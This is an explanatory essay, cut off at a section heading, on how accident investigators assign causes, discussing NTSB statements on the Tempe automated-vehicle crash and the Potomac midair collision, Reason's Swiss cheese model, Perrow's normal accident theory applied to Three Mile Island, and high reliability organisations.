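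The board had already written such a statement about another experimental vehicle. After SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane, broke up on a test flight in 2014, the board said the probable cause was the failure of the plane's builder, Scaled Composites, to protect against a single human error. One possible reason for the difference is that the operator in Tempe knew the rule against using a phone and broke it. Hart and Honoré would have expected people to call a deliberate act the cause.

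Some journalists emphasized later clauses over the first. AZPM, a public broadcaster in Arizona, ran a headline that blamed a distracted driver, while a trade magazine's headline was *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (METRO Magazine, 2019). Transport Topics counted six probable and contributing causes and quoted the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who said the crash was not only about one test drive. Researchers later re-analysed the crash with other accident models.

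### The Washington collision

At 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes the last few minutes in detail.

The jet was approaching runway 1 when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead. The helicopter was following the river along Route 4, a published route that ran close to the approach to runway 33. The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, but poor radio reception kept them from learning that it was circling to runway 33. Their instructor pilot had not positively identified the jet, but he reported the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, meaning that the helicopter crew would keep clear of the jet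 by eye.

Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. At that moment, one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind". The helicopter was also flying above the route's maximum altitude, because the Army had not made sure its pilots understood how far off a working altimeter can be.

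An investigator who stopped at the first human error would have gone no further than the instructor pilot. The NTSB also asked why a helicopter route ran so close to a runway approach. It found that the FAA had not regularly reviewed the route, although its own rules required it to, and that controllers had repeatedly raised concerns. The table summarises the resulting statement beside the one for Tempe.

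| Rank | Tempe | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The operator did not monitor the road or the driving system, because of her phone | The FAA placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, did not review it regularly and did not act on recommendations; the air traffic system relied too heavily on visual separation |
| Also causal | None | The helicopter crew did not keep clear by eye; the tower team, under a high workload and without a process for assessing risk, lost track of the situation; the Army did not make sure pilots knew about altimeter errors |
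| Contributing | Uber's risk assessment, oversight and measures against complacency; the pedestrian's crossing; Arizona's oversight | Limits of the collision-alerting systems; too much traffic; the Army's incomplete safety management; the FAA's failure to implement earlier recommendations and manage safety properly; poor sharing of data |

The Washington statement therefore starts with system-level conditions. It then turns to the pilots and controllers, without naming them, and the board links the controllers' performance to their workload. This makes the statement longer, at about 350 words compared with roughly 120 for Tempe.

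The ranks are also hard to tell apart. The board lists the FAA's failure to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause, but lists its failure to implement earlier NTSB recommendations as a contributing factor. It treats the Army's silence about altimeter errors as causal, but the incomplete safety management that let pilots keep flying too high as only contributing. The board gives no test for separating the ranks, and the counterfactual test cannot rank these causes, just as it could not rank the causes of the forklift injury.

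NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy cited Reason and Leveson in a statement attached to the report, and wrote that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence". But the board's text lists the helicopter crew's error as causal, and in 2019 she voted for the Tempe statement, which put the operator's failure first. Her claim is too strong, because an event can be both a consequence and a cause. The operator's distraction in Tempe resulted from long, uneventful trips and weak oversight, and it was one of the reasons Herzberg died.

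### Crews and organisations

Two reports are too few to show whether the NTSB generally puts people or organisations first. *Distribution of Causes in Selected US Aviation Accident Reports Between 1996 and 2003* (2004), by Michael Holloway of NASA and the computer scientist Chris Johnson, classified the probable and contributory causes that the NTSB had named in a selection of major accidents. Human error appeared more often than any other single factor. Many reports also mentioned management and regulation, but more often as contributory causes than as probable ones.

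Tempe fits that pattern, but Washington does not. The count alone can't prove that investigators were unfair to crews, who may simply have made many mistakes. It also depends on how the two researchers sorted the causes, and it covers reports that are more than twenty years old. Still, it somewhat supports the worry that organisations tend to appear in the less prominent part of the statement.

### Should investigators stop naming one?

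In her *CAST Handbook* (2019), a guide to her method of analysing accidents, Leveson argues that the idea of cause in investigations needs to change. She says people like root causes because finding one gives them a sense of control. They then fix a symptom, leave the process that produced it in place, and have to deal with a different symptom later. She also regards blame as a legal or moral idea that has no place in engineering. She wants investigators to explain why the controls that should have prevented the accident did not work, including those managers and regulators were supposed to provide, rather than select one failure as the root or probable cause.

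Her argument works well against the Tempe statement. A company that read only its first sentence might fire the operator, tighten its phone ban and keep putting one person in each car. Her argument is weaker against the Washington statement, which already describes missing controls, though it ranks them.

Defenders of a short statement can reply that a board can vote on it, journalists can publicise it and officials can act on it. Voting commits the members to a precise text, and an agency under investigation cannot weaken it. But the members also vote on findings and recommendations, so they would lose little of this discipline without a probable cause. For the Washington collision, they approved 74 findings, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

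Regulators can also act before investigators name a probable cause. Five weeks into the Washington investigation, the NTSB urgently recommended that the FAA close part of Route 4 whenever aircraft were landing on runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction. Three days later the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts altogether. The board voted on the probable cause ten months later, in January 2026.

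The best reason to keep a short statement is publicity. The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations, and an agency can ignore a recommendation more easily than news coverage. Homendy recalled that after two earlier airline crashes, the NTSB closed 13 recommendations to the FAA as unacceptable because the FAA had taken no action. Few people will read the full Washington report of nearly 400 pages, but in *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC*, Skores could tell CNN's audience in one sentence that several parts of the government had failed.

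That benefit comes from keeping the statement short, so the board could compromise by voting on a short paragraph of causes without ranking one as the probable cause and the others as contributory. Congress might not need to change the law, since the board already treated several separate failures as causal in the Washington statement.

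## What did the Swiss cheese model change?

Homendy's remark that human error is a consequence closely follows James Reason, the University of Manchester psychologist she cited. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) described errors as "consequences rather than causes", arising from conditions further up in an organisation. His Swiss cheese model, which pictures an accident as holes lining up in slices of cheese, is one of the most popular models in safety work.

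### How Reason developed it

Reason studied everyday slips before he studied disasters. In the early 1970s he was making tea while his cat howled for food, and he put a spoonful of cat food in the teapot. The mistake wasn't random, because the tasks were similar and he was doing both at once. He began to collect such errors from himself, his wife and his students. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) tells this story and traces how the disasters of the 1980s, such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, turned his attention to organisations. In 1987 John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew some overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub, and Reason added the holes.

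Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguished two ways in which people contribute to accidents. Active failures are errors and rule violations that do harm at once, usually committed by front-line workers such as pilots, train drivers and nurses. Latent failures are decisions or actions, usually by designers, managers, regulators or maintenance staff, whose harm may stay hidden for years. Reason compared them to pathogens that a person carries without being ill. On Wreathall's advice, he later called them latent conditions, because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake.

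His example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized. Leaving the doors open was an active failure. The latent conditions included a crew that was too small and overworked, and pressure from managers to keep to a tight timetable. The local triggers were an unusually high tide and an unsuitable dock, which had left the ship lying low at the bow.

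In the 1990 diagram, only the last of the five planes stood for defences. The other four stood for senior decision makers, line managers, the conditions of work (for example, whether staff had the right skills) and the work itself. Reason published several more versions before he simplified the model for doctors in 2000. He now drew every slice as a defence, such as an alarm, a surgeon or a procedure, and used the image of Swiss cheese, which Rob Lee, an Australian air safety official, had suggested. Unlike the holes in cheese, those in a defence keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up.

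In this version, some latent conditions, such as fatigue and understaffing, make errors more likely. Others weaken a defence directly, as when an alarm gives so many false warnings that nobody trusts it. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes and latent conditions to the swamp where they breed. He argued that it is better for managers to drain the swamp than to swat the mosquitoes one at a time.

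### What investigators began to look for

Reason wanted investigators to find out how and why the defences failed, rather than who had blundered. If an inquiry into the ferry accident stopped at the first human error, it would look no further than the crew. Under Reason's model, the investigator also asks why so few people had so much to do and who set the timetable. Reason argued that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people, so if a company replaces the person without changing the circumstances, the replacement is likely to make a similar error.

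He supported this with figures from the nuclear industry. Analysts at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had identified 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. They attributed 52 per cent to human performance, 33 per cent to design and 7 per cent to manufacturing. Reason concluded that people had created at least 92 per cent of the causes but operators had initiated only about 8 per cent.

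That 8 per cent is far below Heinrich's 88, but it also depends on how the analysts sorted the causes. Failures to follow procedures made up 16 per cent of the human performance problems, or about 8 per cent of all the root causes, which is probably where Reason got his figure. Lack of knowledge or training accounted for another 9 per cent, some of which a stricter analyst could have attributed to the operators.

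Reason credited the move towards organisational explanations to the official inquiries into Zeebrugge and the 1987 fire at King's Cross underground station in London, which had already traced those disasters to bad design and management. He added a general account that investigators could apply to other accidents, and a memorable picture. By 2004 the Swiss cheese model was the popular template for studying human factors in transport accidents, according to *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* (Young, Shorrock and colleagues, 2004).

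The model's diagram may have spread faster than the theory behind it. Larouzee and Le Coze recount a survey of health professionals who were comfortable using the model. Only 30 per cent recognised an active error as one of the holes, and about half thought the arrow through the holes led to an error rather than an accident. Most knew that closing a hole would make the system safer, but few chose the option of adding another barrier. Larouzee and Le Coze think this looseness helped the model, because managers, engineers and regulators could all discuss one drawing. The same looseness could also let them agree on the drawing while disagreeing about what it means.

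### Four safeguards and one float

Several layers of defence protect people extremely well if the layers fail independently. Imagine a depot where a pump fills a fuel tank. Four safeguards prevent an overflow: the pump switches off when the tank is full, an alarm sounds in the control room, an operator watches the level on a screen, and an emergency valve can shut the inlet. Suppose each of them fails once in 100 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the tank would overflow without them. If the failures are independent, all four fail together with a probability of

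1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/100,000,000,

or once in 100 million demands.

Now suppose that all four safeguards rely on the same float inside the tank, and that the float sticks once in 10,000 demands. The pump then keeps running, the alarm stays silent, the screen shows a half-full tank and the valve stays open. The chance of an overflow becomes

1/10,000 + almost 1/100,000,000 ≈ 1/10,000.

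The tank overflows about 10,000 times as often as first calculated. An inspector who checked the safeguards one by one would hardly notice the problem, because each fails on 1.01 per cent of demands instead of 1 per cent.

The shared float also changes which improvements are worth paying for.

| Change | Overflow rate without a shared float | Overflow rate with the shared float |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 10,000 |
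| Add a fifth safeguard, as reliable as the others | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 10,000, if it uses the same float |
| Make each of the four safeguards ten times as reliable | 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Make the float stick a tenth as often | not applicable | about 1 in 100,000 |

Real defences share weaknesses too. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes three checks that help prevent surgery on the wrong part of the body. Staff mark left and right on X-rays, the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and the mark is checked against the records in the operating room. All three can fail at once in an emergency, because a surgeon who first meets an unconscious patient on the operating table has little time for any of them.

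Leveson objects that the Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers. Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who defends Reason, replies that barriers often depend on one another but that this is not a flaw in the model. Reason's theory allows for shared weaknesses, since one cut to a maintenance budget can weaken a pump, an alarm and a valve together. But the drawing shows separate slices with separate holes, so a reader could wrongly multiply the barriers' failure probabilities as if they were independent.

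### Are latent conditions too easy to find?

Other critics complained that Reason never specified what the holes are. His drawing doesn't show an investigator how to relate a wrecked aircraft to the slices. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, two of these critics, responded in 2000 with a classification of human factors in accidents. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues describe the theory as having four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, supervision, and the influence of the organisation.

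Investigators can use a list of levels to decide where to look, but not to judge whether what they find contributed to the accident. Every organisation has an out-of-date manual or an overdue repair somewhere, so anyone who searches for latent conditions after an accident will find some. Young and colleagues objected to a "tenacious and dogmatic search for latent conditions", which they thought could turn into a witch-hunt against managers even when the main factor was an ordinary human error. Reason had raised a similar concern in 1997, when he wrote that the pendulum might have swung too far towards causes remote from the accident in time and place.

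The counterfactual test removes some of these false leads. An out-of-date fire manual at the ferry's company, for example, would not belong in the explanation, because the ship would have capsized even with an up-to-date one. The test helps less with vague factors such as "pressure from managers".

Hopkins accepts that hindsight bias can distort a decision about blame, but argues that when investigators want to prevent the next accident, knowing the outcome helps them see what the people involved could not. That is true, but an investigator who blames nobody can still overrate a weakness because it came just before a disaster, and the company may then spend its safety budget on the wrong repair.

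In 1990, Reason wrote that his comparison of latent failures with pathogens would fail if people could recognise these failures only after an accident. Researchers needed to find general indicators of an organisation's health and show that these were connected with accidents in many kinds of system. Reason worked on such indicators in Tripod, a project that Shell funded in the late 1980s.

Reason later reviewed the model with Hollnagel and Jean Paries in a 2006 report for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. In a passage quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, he accepted that no crucial experiment could refute the Swiss cheese model and said he had never intended it as a scientific model of that sort. This is fair for the picture, since almost any accident can be drawn as holes lining up, but the claim that latent conditions make accidents more likely could be tested and found false.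 For example, a researcher could score 100 fuel depots on staffing, maintenance and procedures, then check after five years whether the depots with poor scores had more spills.

### The dispute with Leveson and Dekker

Leveson regards the Swiss cheese model as Heinrich's domino model with slices of cheese instead of dominoes. She says it assumes a chain of failures with a single root cause, puts too much weight on human error, and overlooks causes that people created years before the accident. Hopkins rejects each of these claims. Unlike a falling domino, a failed barrier in Reason's model does not normally make the next one fail. The model allows for several latent conditions, which may be years old. It also does not require an error by a frontline worker. Hopkins cites the two space shuttle accidents, in which the crews did nothing unsafe.

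Hopkins is mostly right, though he relies on the 1997 version. The 1990 diagram looks more like Heinrich's dominoes. It has five planes, just as Heinrich had five dominoes, and Reason wrote that the effects of bad decisions at the top pass down through the planes and take a different form at each. Even then, he allowed for more than a single chain of causes. Poor training could produce several problems on the shop floor, and one problem, such as time pressure, could come from several management failures.

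Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher known for criticising the idea of human error, makes a more philosophical objection. He associates the model with Newton's physics, which he says requires every effect to have an equal cause, and objects that small, banal causes can produce a disaster. Hopkins answers that Newton's third law concerns forces and doesn't imply that small causes have only small effects. Pulling a trigger, for example, takes little force but can kill someone. Dekker also argues that in everyday work nobody can ever know enough to predict the future. Hopkins replies that investigators don't need to predict it, only to know what would have prevented the accident.

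Dekker's earlier criticism, from 2006, is harder to answer. He argued that people who picture an organisation as a set of separate parts will try to improve each part without considering how the parts work together. The depot's inspector makes this mistake by testing four safeguards and missing the float.

Larouzee and Le Coze also defend Reason in their "critique of the criticism". They point out that the critics focus on the simple drawing from 2000 and ignore his other versions, and that Leveson misreads the unsafe act as the last event in the model, when the last event is the accident. They add that a critic can build a reputation, or sell a rival method, by attacking the market leader. Reason and Wreathall had their own consulting company, so both sides had commercial interests, but those interests don't settle who is right.

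### Linear or systemic?

Hollnagel classes the Swiss cheese model as complex linear, like the eight investigation manuals he helped to compare. Reason still considered it systemic in 2008, and Larouzee and Le Coze agree. Reason's defenders call a model systemic if it covers the whole organisation, including its senior managers, whereas Hollnagel requires that causes and effects act on each other, so that an accident can emerge from their interaction.

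The Tempe crash shows why the difference matters. Uber's test car had two obvious layers of defence, the automated driving system and the operator, and in the cheese drawing each has its own holes. The NTSB linked the operator's distraction to automation complacency, so the reliability of the first layer helped to open the hole in the second. Complacency can count as a latent condition in Reason's theory, but his drawing cannot show that one slice changed another.

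In 1995, Reason published a version of the model with arrows running in both directions between the organisation, the workplace and the defences, but he soon dropped it. *Hot cheese* proposes another revision, partly in response to complaints that the original is too simple and static.

The familiar model is therefore systemic in scope, because it directs investigators to managers and designers, as Reason intended. But it fits better with the complex linear models, because it still explains an accident as a hazard passing in one direction through weaknesses. It does not fit well with accidents in which every part works as designed, which Leveson built her own model, STAMP, to explain. An investigator can always call the missing safeguard a hole, but usually only after the accident has revealed that it was missing. Researchers have since applied the Swiss cheese model and its rivals to the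 same train derailment, at Grayrigg in England, to see how much the choice of model affects the findings.

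## Are some accidents built into the system?

The inspector who missed the shared float could have found it by studying the depot's drawings. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought some technologies contain so many hidden connections like this that no designer could find them all. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that such systems will eventually have serious accidents, however hard people try to prevent them. He developed the theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania.

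### Complexity and coupling

A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily see. In an old house, the shower may run hot when somebody flushes the toilet downstairs, because both draw cold water from the same pipe. The person in the shower can't see the toilet and may blame the boiler. Perrow called the opposite kind of interaction linear, as on an assembly line, where a jammed machine holds up the next one and everyone can see why.

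Tight coupling means a process has little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. A cook can leave a stew for ten minutes to answer the door, but caramel will burn in that time.

Perrow treated the two properties as separate and drew a chart with four cells. The examples below come from his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
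| Tight coupling | A dam: people can understand a failure easily, but may be unable to stop it spreading | A nuclear power plant: failures can combine in baffling ways, and quickly |
| Loose coupling | An assembly line: the trouble is visible, and there is time to deal with it | A university: surprises are common, but staff can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision |

The dangerous cell is the top right, where two or more small failures can interact in a way that no designer or trainer anticipated, defeat the safeguards and bring down the system before the operators understand what is happening. Perrow called this a system accident, or normal accident. He distinguished it from the far more common component failure accident, in which something breaks and the consequences follow a foreseeable path.

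By "normal" Perrow meant that the possibility is inherent in the system, not that such accidents are frequent. Dying is normal for human beings, he pointed out, but each of us does it only once. Suppose that each of 100 plants has one chance in 1,000 of a system accident every year. An engineer who spends 40 years at one plant will probably never see one, since the chance of that is about 4 per cent. But the chance of at least one accident somewhere among the 100 plants within 30 years is

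1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 95 per cent.

### Three Mile Island, step by step

The reactor at Three Mile Island heated water in a sealed loop of pipes. That water passed its heat to a second loop, where water boiled in steam generators and the steam drove a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with steam in its upper part, kept the first loop at high pressure.

1. *The feedwater stops.* Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down within two seconds and the reactor within about eight, as their designers intended. The fuel still gave off about 6 per cent as much heat as before and needed cooling. The operators knew about the shutdown from their alarms and had trained for it.
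2. *The backup valves are closed.* Three emergency pumps started, but a closed valve on each of the two supply lines kept their water from the steam generators. Staff had closed both valves for a test two days earlier, and investigators never established why they were closed during the accident. An operator saw that the pumps were running. Two lights showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Someone noticed after eight minutes, and an operator opened the valves. The delay did little damage, but it distracted the crew.
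3. *The relief valve sticks.* Pressure had risen in the first loop, so a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and cooling water poured out. A light on the control panel went off, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving the command to open, not its actual position.
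4. *The drain pipe is hot.* Under the plant's procedures, a high temperature in the pipe below the relief valve was a sign that the valve was open. The operators could read the temperature, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the pipe was usually hot.
5. *The operators reduce the cooling water.* After two minutes, emergency pumps began to inject about 1,000 gallons a minute into the first loop. The operators saw the pressurizer filling up. They had learned never to let it fill completely, because they would then struggle to control the pressure. So they switched off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. No instrument measured the water level around the core, so they judged it from the pressurizer. The water there was rising because it was expanding and, soon afterwards, because steam in the reactor was pushing it upwards, much as milk rises in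 a pan when it boils. The operators could also see that the pressure was falling, which should have suggested a leak.
6. *Somebody stops the leak.* At 6:22 a.m. the operators shut a backup valve, 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. Perrow credits the insight of someone who had just arrived. By then the top of the core was out of the water and badly overheated.

More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the computer's printout later fell an hour and a half behind. Each clue to the leak also had a harmless explanation, such as a pipe that was always hot or an instrument that had been unreliable before.

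About half of the core melted. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the small release of radioactivity had no detectable effects on anyone's health.

People soon disagreed about the cause. Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, blamed the operators. A commission appointed by the President criticised everyone but called the operators' actions the major cause. Consultants to the NRC attributed the same errors to poor equipment design, procedures and training. Rosztoczy's *Root Causes of the Three Mile Island Accident* instead examines why the relief valve stuck and stresses that designers must make such a part reliable in an emergency as well as in normal operation. Accounts also differ on the number of failures. Eight days after the accident, the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) listed six, while Perrow's encyclopedia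 article counts four, each of which the operators could have handled easily on its own.

In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow defended the operators' decision to reduce the flow of water, which some experts at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, would also have advised. He called the decision a retrospective error because it became an error only once people understood the accident.

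### How a safety device can cause an accident

Perrow argued that every safeguard added after such an accident is another part that can fail or interact with the rest of the system. The light that misled the operators was itself an improvement that the plant had installed after an earlier failure of the same valve.

The plant had between 1,000 and 2,000 valves. With 1,000 valves, operators could in principle practise for the failure of each one. But 1,000 valves form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and one more valve adds 1,000 new pairs. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can check every one. The industry therefore trained operators for accidents the designers had anticipated, which usually had one main cause.

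*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a clear case of a safety feature causing an accident. In 1966, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for extra safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. New instructions can do similar harm. After Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox told operators to keep the emergency water flowing, but Perrow reports that this proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and the company went back to instructions closer to the old ones.

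A backup can also make people bolder. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals at each joint of its booster rockets, and managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the second seal. The failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second.

These cases prove that safety devices can cause accidents, but not that they cause more accidents than they prevent. Showing that would also require counting the accidents the devices prevented.

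### Organisations with good records

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and other researchers approached the question from the opposite side. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including two American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and firefighting teams. Their high reliability theory holds that an organisation can avoid system accidents through the way it works. Weick and his colleagues listed five habits:

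- People worry about failure, and treat small mistakes as warnings.
- They distrust simple explanations.
- They pay close attention to what is happening at the front line.
- They prepare to recover from surprises.
- In a crisis, they defer to experience over rank.

Perrow thought that complex, tightly coupled systems have contradictory needs. Tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, because there is no time to think, while complexity requires freedom at the front line, because only the people there can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. He doubted that any organisation could provide both, but aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing, seemed to manage it.

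But the carrier is an easy case. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that the only decision the sailor may make is to call off a landing, and doing so is nearly always safe over an empty sea. At a busy airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway, a conflict they could not have known about from the cockpit.

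The researchers also chose organisations because they had good records, which makes it hard to tell whether the five habits produced those records. Organisations with many accidents might have the same habits. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organisation meets this definition. If every second counts as an occasion to fail, an organisation with one catastrophe a day still avoids 86,399 others.

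In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system, and concluded that Perrow's explained them better. Training was often ineffective, and organisations frequently failed to learn from accidents, or learned the wrong lesson, because their own interests interfered.

Leveson and her colleagues reply that the near misses can support either side, since they can be read as showing either how close the country came to disaster or how well the defences held. That is a fair objection to a count of near misses, but less so to Sagan's evidence about learning, because high reliability theory says such organisations do learn. A better reason for caution is that Sagan looked for accidents and near misses, just as the other researchers had looked for good records.

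### Hopkins's objections

Hopkins, who defended Reason's model against Leveson and Dekker, is much more critical of Perrow's. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he argues that the theory's concepts are ill-defined, that it applies to very few accidents and that it offers little guidance for policy. He also argues that attempts to extend it with ideas about organisations and group interests, such as those Sagan used, replace the theory rather than expand it.

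Perrow partly concedes that complexity and coupling are hard to measure. In a footnote to his book, he admits that he might have judged a system's complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. If so, the chart restates the accident record and cannot explain it.

Perrow also accepts that few accidents qualify as system accidents. He wrote that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the losses of Challenger and the oil tanker Exxon Valdez were not truly system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) declared that all four had borne out his warnings "perfectly". Other writers use the label loosely too, and Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, extend it to AI.

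Hopkins then goes after the best example. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, argues that ordinary management failures, especially in passing on information, readily explain what happened. Perrow supplies much of the evidence himself:

- The same type of relief valve had failed at least 11 times at other plants.
- In September 1977 it stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there also cut back the emergency water. They found the fault before it damaged the core, which was running at only 9 per cent of capacity.
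- An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox investigated and proposed a warning to every plant with similar equipment. The memo reached the customer service department, whose manager gave it low priority, and the company sent no warning until after Three Mile Island.
- Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, separately described how such an accident could unfold. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer him.

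Perrow replied that these became warnings only in hindsight. American plants sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and nobody could have known in advance which ones would matter. Some of the company's experts also feared that the proposed instruction would cause the problem the operators were trying to avoid.

The reply works for the 2,000 reports but not for the memo, because engineers had already picked out one event, explained it and proposed a remedy by the time the memo reached customer service. Michelson's analysis is also a problem for Perrow, who defines a system accident by interactions that nobody could anticipate. Michelson, an engineer, had anticipated this one. The accident doesn't fit Perrow's description of the purest system accident either, in which nobody did anything seriously wrong. Perrow later wrote that the people who ran the plant did not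 appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents.

Hopkins's own explanation has a weakness that Perrow identified. Investigators find bad conditions at the plant that had the accident, but rarely look for the same conditions at plants that did not. Memos get lost in every large company, so to show that poor communication made the difference at Three Mile Island, Hopkins would need to compare it with plants that had equally poor communication but no accident. Still, his explanation gives managers something to fix, and it takes the blame off the operators as effectively as Perrow's does.

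### What designers can change

Leveson and her colleagues think that both schools overlook engineering design. Engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled to make each design, but Perrow places whole industries on his chart, as if all nuclear plants or all aircraft were equally complex. Air traffic control has a good safety record partly because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake. High reliability researchers nevertheless cite it as a tightly coupled system that stays safe through good organisation.

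Leveson and colleagues also argue that the chart does not match the accident record. Nuclear weapons are in the dangerous cell, but none has detonated by accident. Mining is in a safer part of the chart but has killed many people. This objection is only partly fair, because Perrow was predicting system accidents, and he attributed most mine accidents to component failures. But it does show that the chart is a poor guide to overall danger. The chart also leaves out how much harm a system can do, which is why a university can share a column with a nuclear plant.

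Designers have better options than adding backups. They can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove connections that a process does not need, or shape plugs so that they fit only the right way round. They can also limit the harm without predicting every cause. Lifeboats, for example, can save people whatever makes the ship sink.

The accident at Three Mile Island led to one such change. Babcock & Wilcox had designed the reactor to keep running when the turbine stopped, which saved money but relied on the relief valve to control the pressure. After the accident, the company changed its reactors to shut down whenever the turbine stopped, so that they depended less on the valve.

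Perrow's encyclopedia article recommends redesigning the most dangerous systems to make them more linear and loosely coupled, or else scaling them back or abandoning them. Dulac and colleagues are therefore unfair to it when they say that the only engineering solution Perrow considers is redundancy, meaning backup parts. Their real disagreement is over how much redesign can achieve at an acceptable cost. Perrow points out that complex, tightly coupled designs are often more efficient, and he doubted that the executives who profit from them would give up that efficiency.

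### Could any observation refute the theory?

When the theory predicts only that a kind of plant will *eventually* have a system accident, no number of years without one can disprove the prediction. It also tells us little, because any accident with a constant yearly chance above zero will happen eventually, whether in a bakery or a reactor.

In 1981, however, Perrow predicted about 16 serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants in the next five years, having counted at least 16 before Three Mile Island. He estimated that the plants would run for a combined 400 years in that period, which works out to one event per 25 years of plant operation. If such events happened independently at that rate, the chance of five years without any would be e^−16, or about one in nine million. Five years without any would therefore have refuted his prediction, but only if everyone had agreed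 beforehand on what counted as a near accident, which his article doesn't define.

The record of severe accidents is less favourable to Perrow. The NRC still ranks Three Mile Island as the most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant. He could answer that system accidents are rare, or that the industry has made its plants less complex. But the industry also improved its training, instruments and equipment after 1979. If those improvements explain the record, they achieved more than he expected when he wrote that normal accidents "cannot be prevented".

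Perrow's claim about *where* system accidents happen is easier to test. Engineers could rate the complexity and coupling of many oil refineries, which all have similar hazards, without knowing their accident histories. Other researchers, who had not seen the ratings, would then count the accidents in which failures interacted unexpectedly. Perrow's footnote calls for a test like this, with stricter definitions and systems he had not already studied. If the refineries with high ratings had no more system accidents than the others, he would be wrong about what makes an accident normal.

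## How does an AcciMap trace an accident up to company and government decisions?

Perrow doubted that executives would give up efficient designs for safer ones. Jens Rasmussen, who described the stop rules that investigators follow, made commercial pressure for efficiency central to his explanation of accidents. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he argued that ordinary decisions at every level of society, from government to the shop floor, can combine to cause a disaster. He illustrated this with an AcciMap, a diagram that arranges the factors behind an accident by level and links them with arrows.

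### Orders down, information up

Rasmussen saw safety as a problem of control. People at each level try to keep a dangerous process within safe limits by directing the level below, and they need information from that level to know whether they are succeeding.

| Level | What it sends down | What it needs from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Laws | Safety reviews and accident analyses |
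| Regulators and industry associations | Regulations | Incident reports |
| Company | Company policy | Reviews of operations |
| Management | Plans | Logs and work reports |
| Staff | Actions | Observations and data |
| Work | (the hazardous process itself) | |

A law is too general to specify which valve a worker should close, so people at each level have to add details. Technology also changes faster than management, and management changes faster than legislation. Rasmussen reported that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules, by which time the equipment may have changed.

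Controlling a hazard depends as much on information passed up the hierarchy as on orders passed down. Rasmussen wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." For example, a regulator who never hears about a leak cannot respond to it.

### How work drifts towards danger

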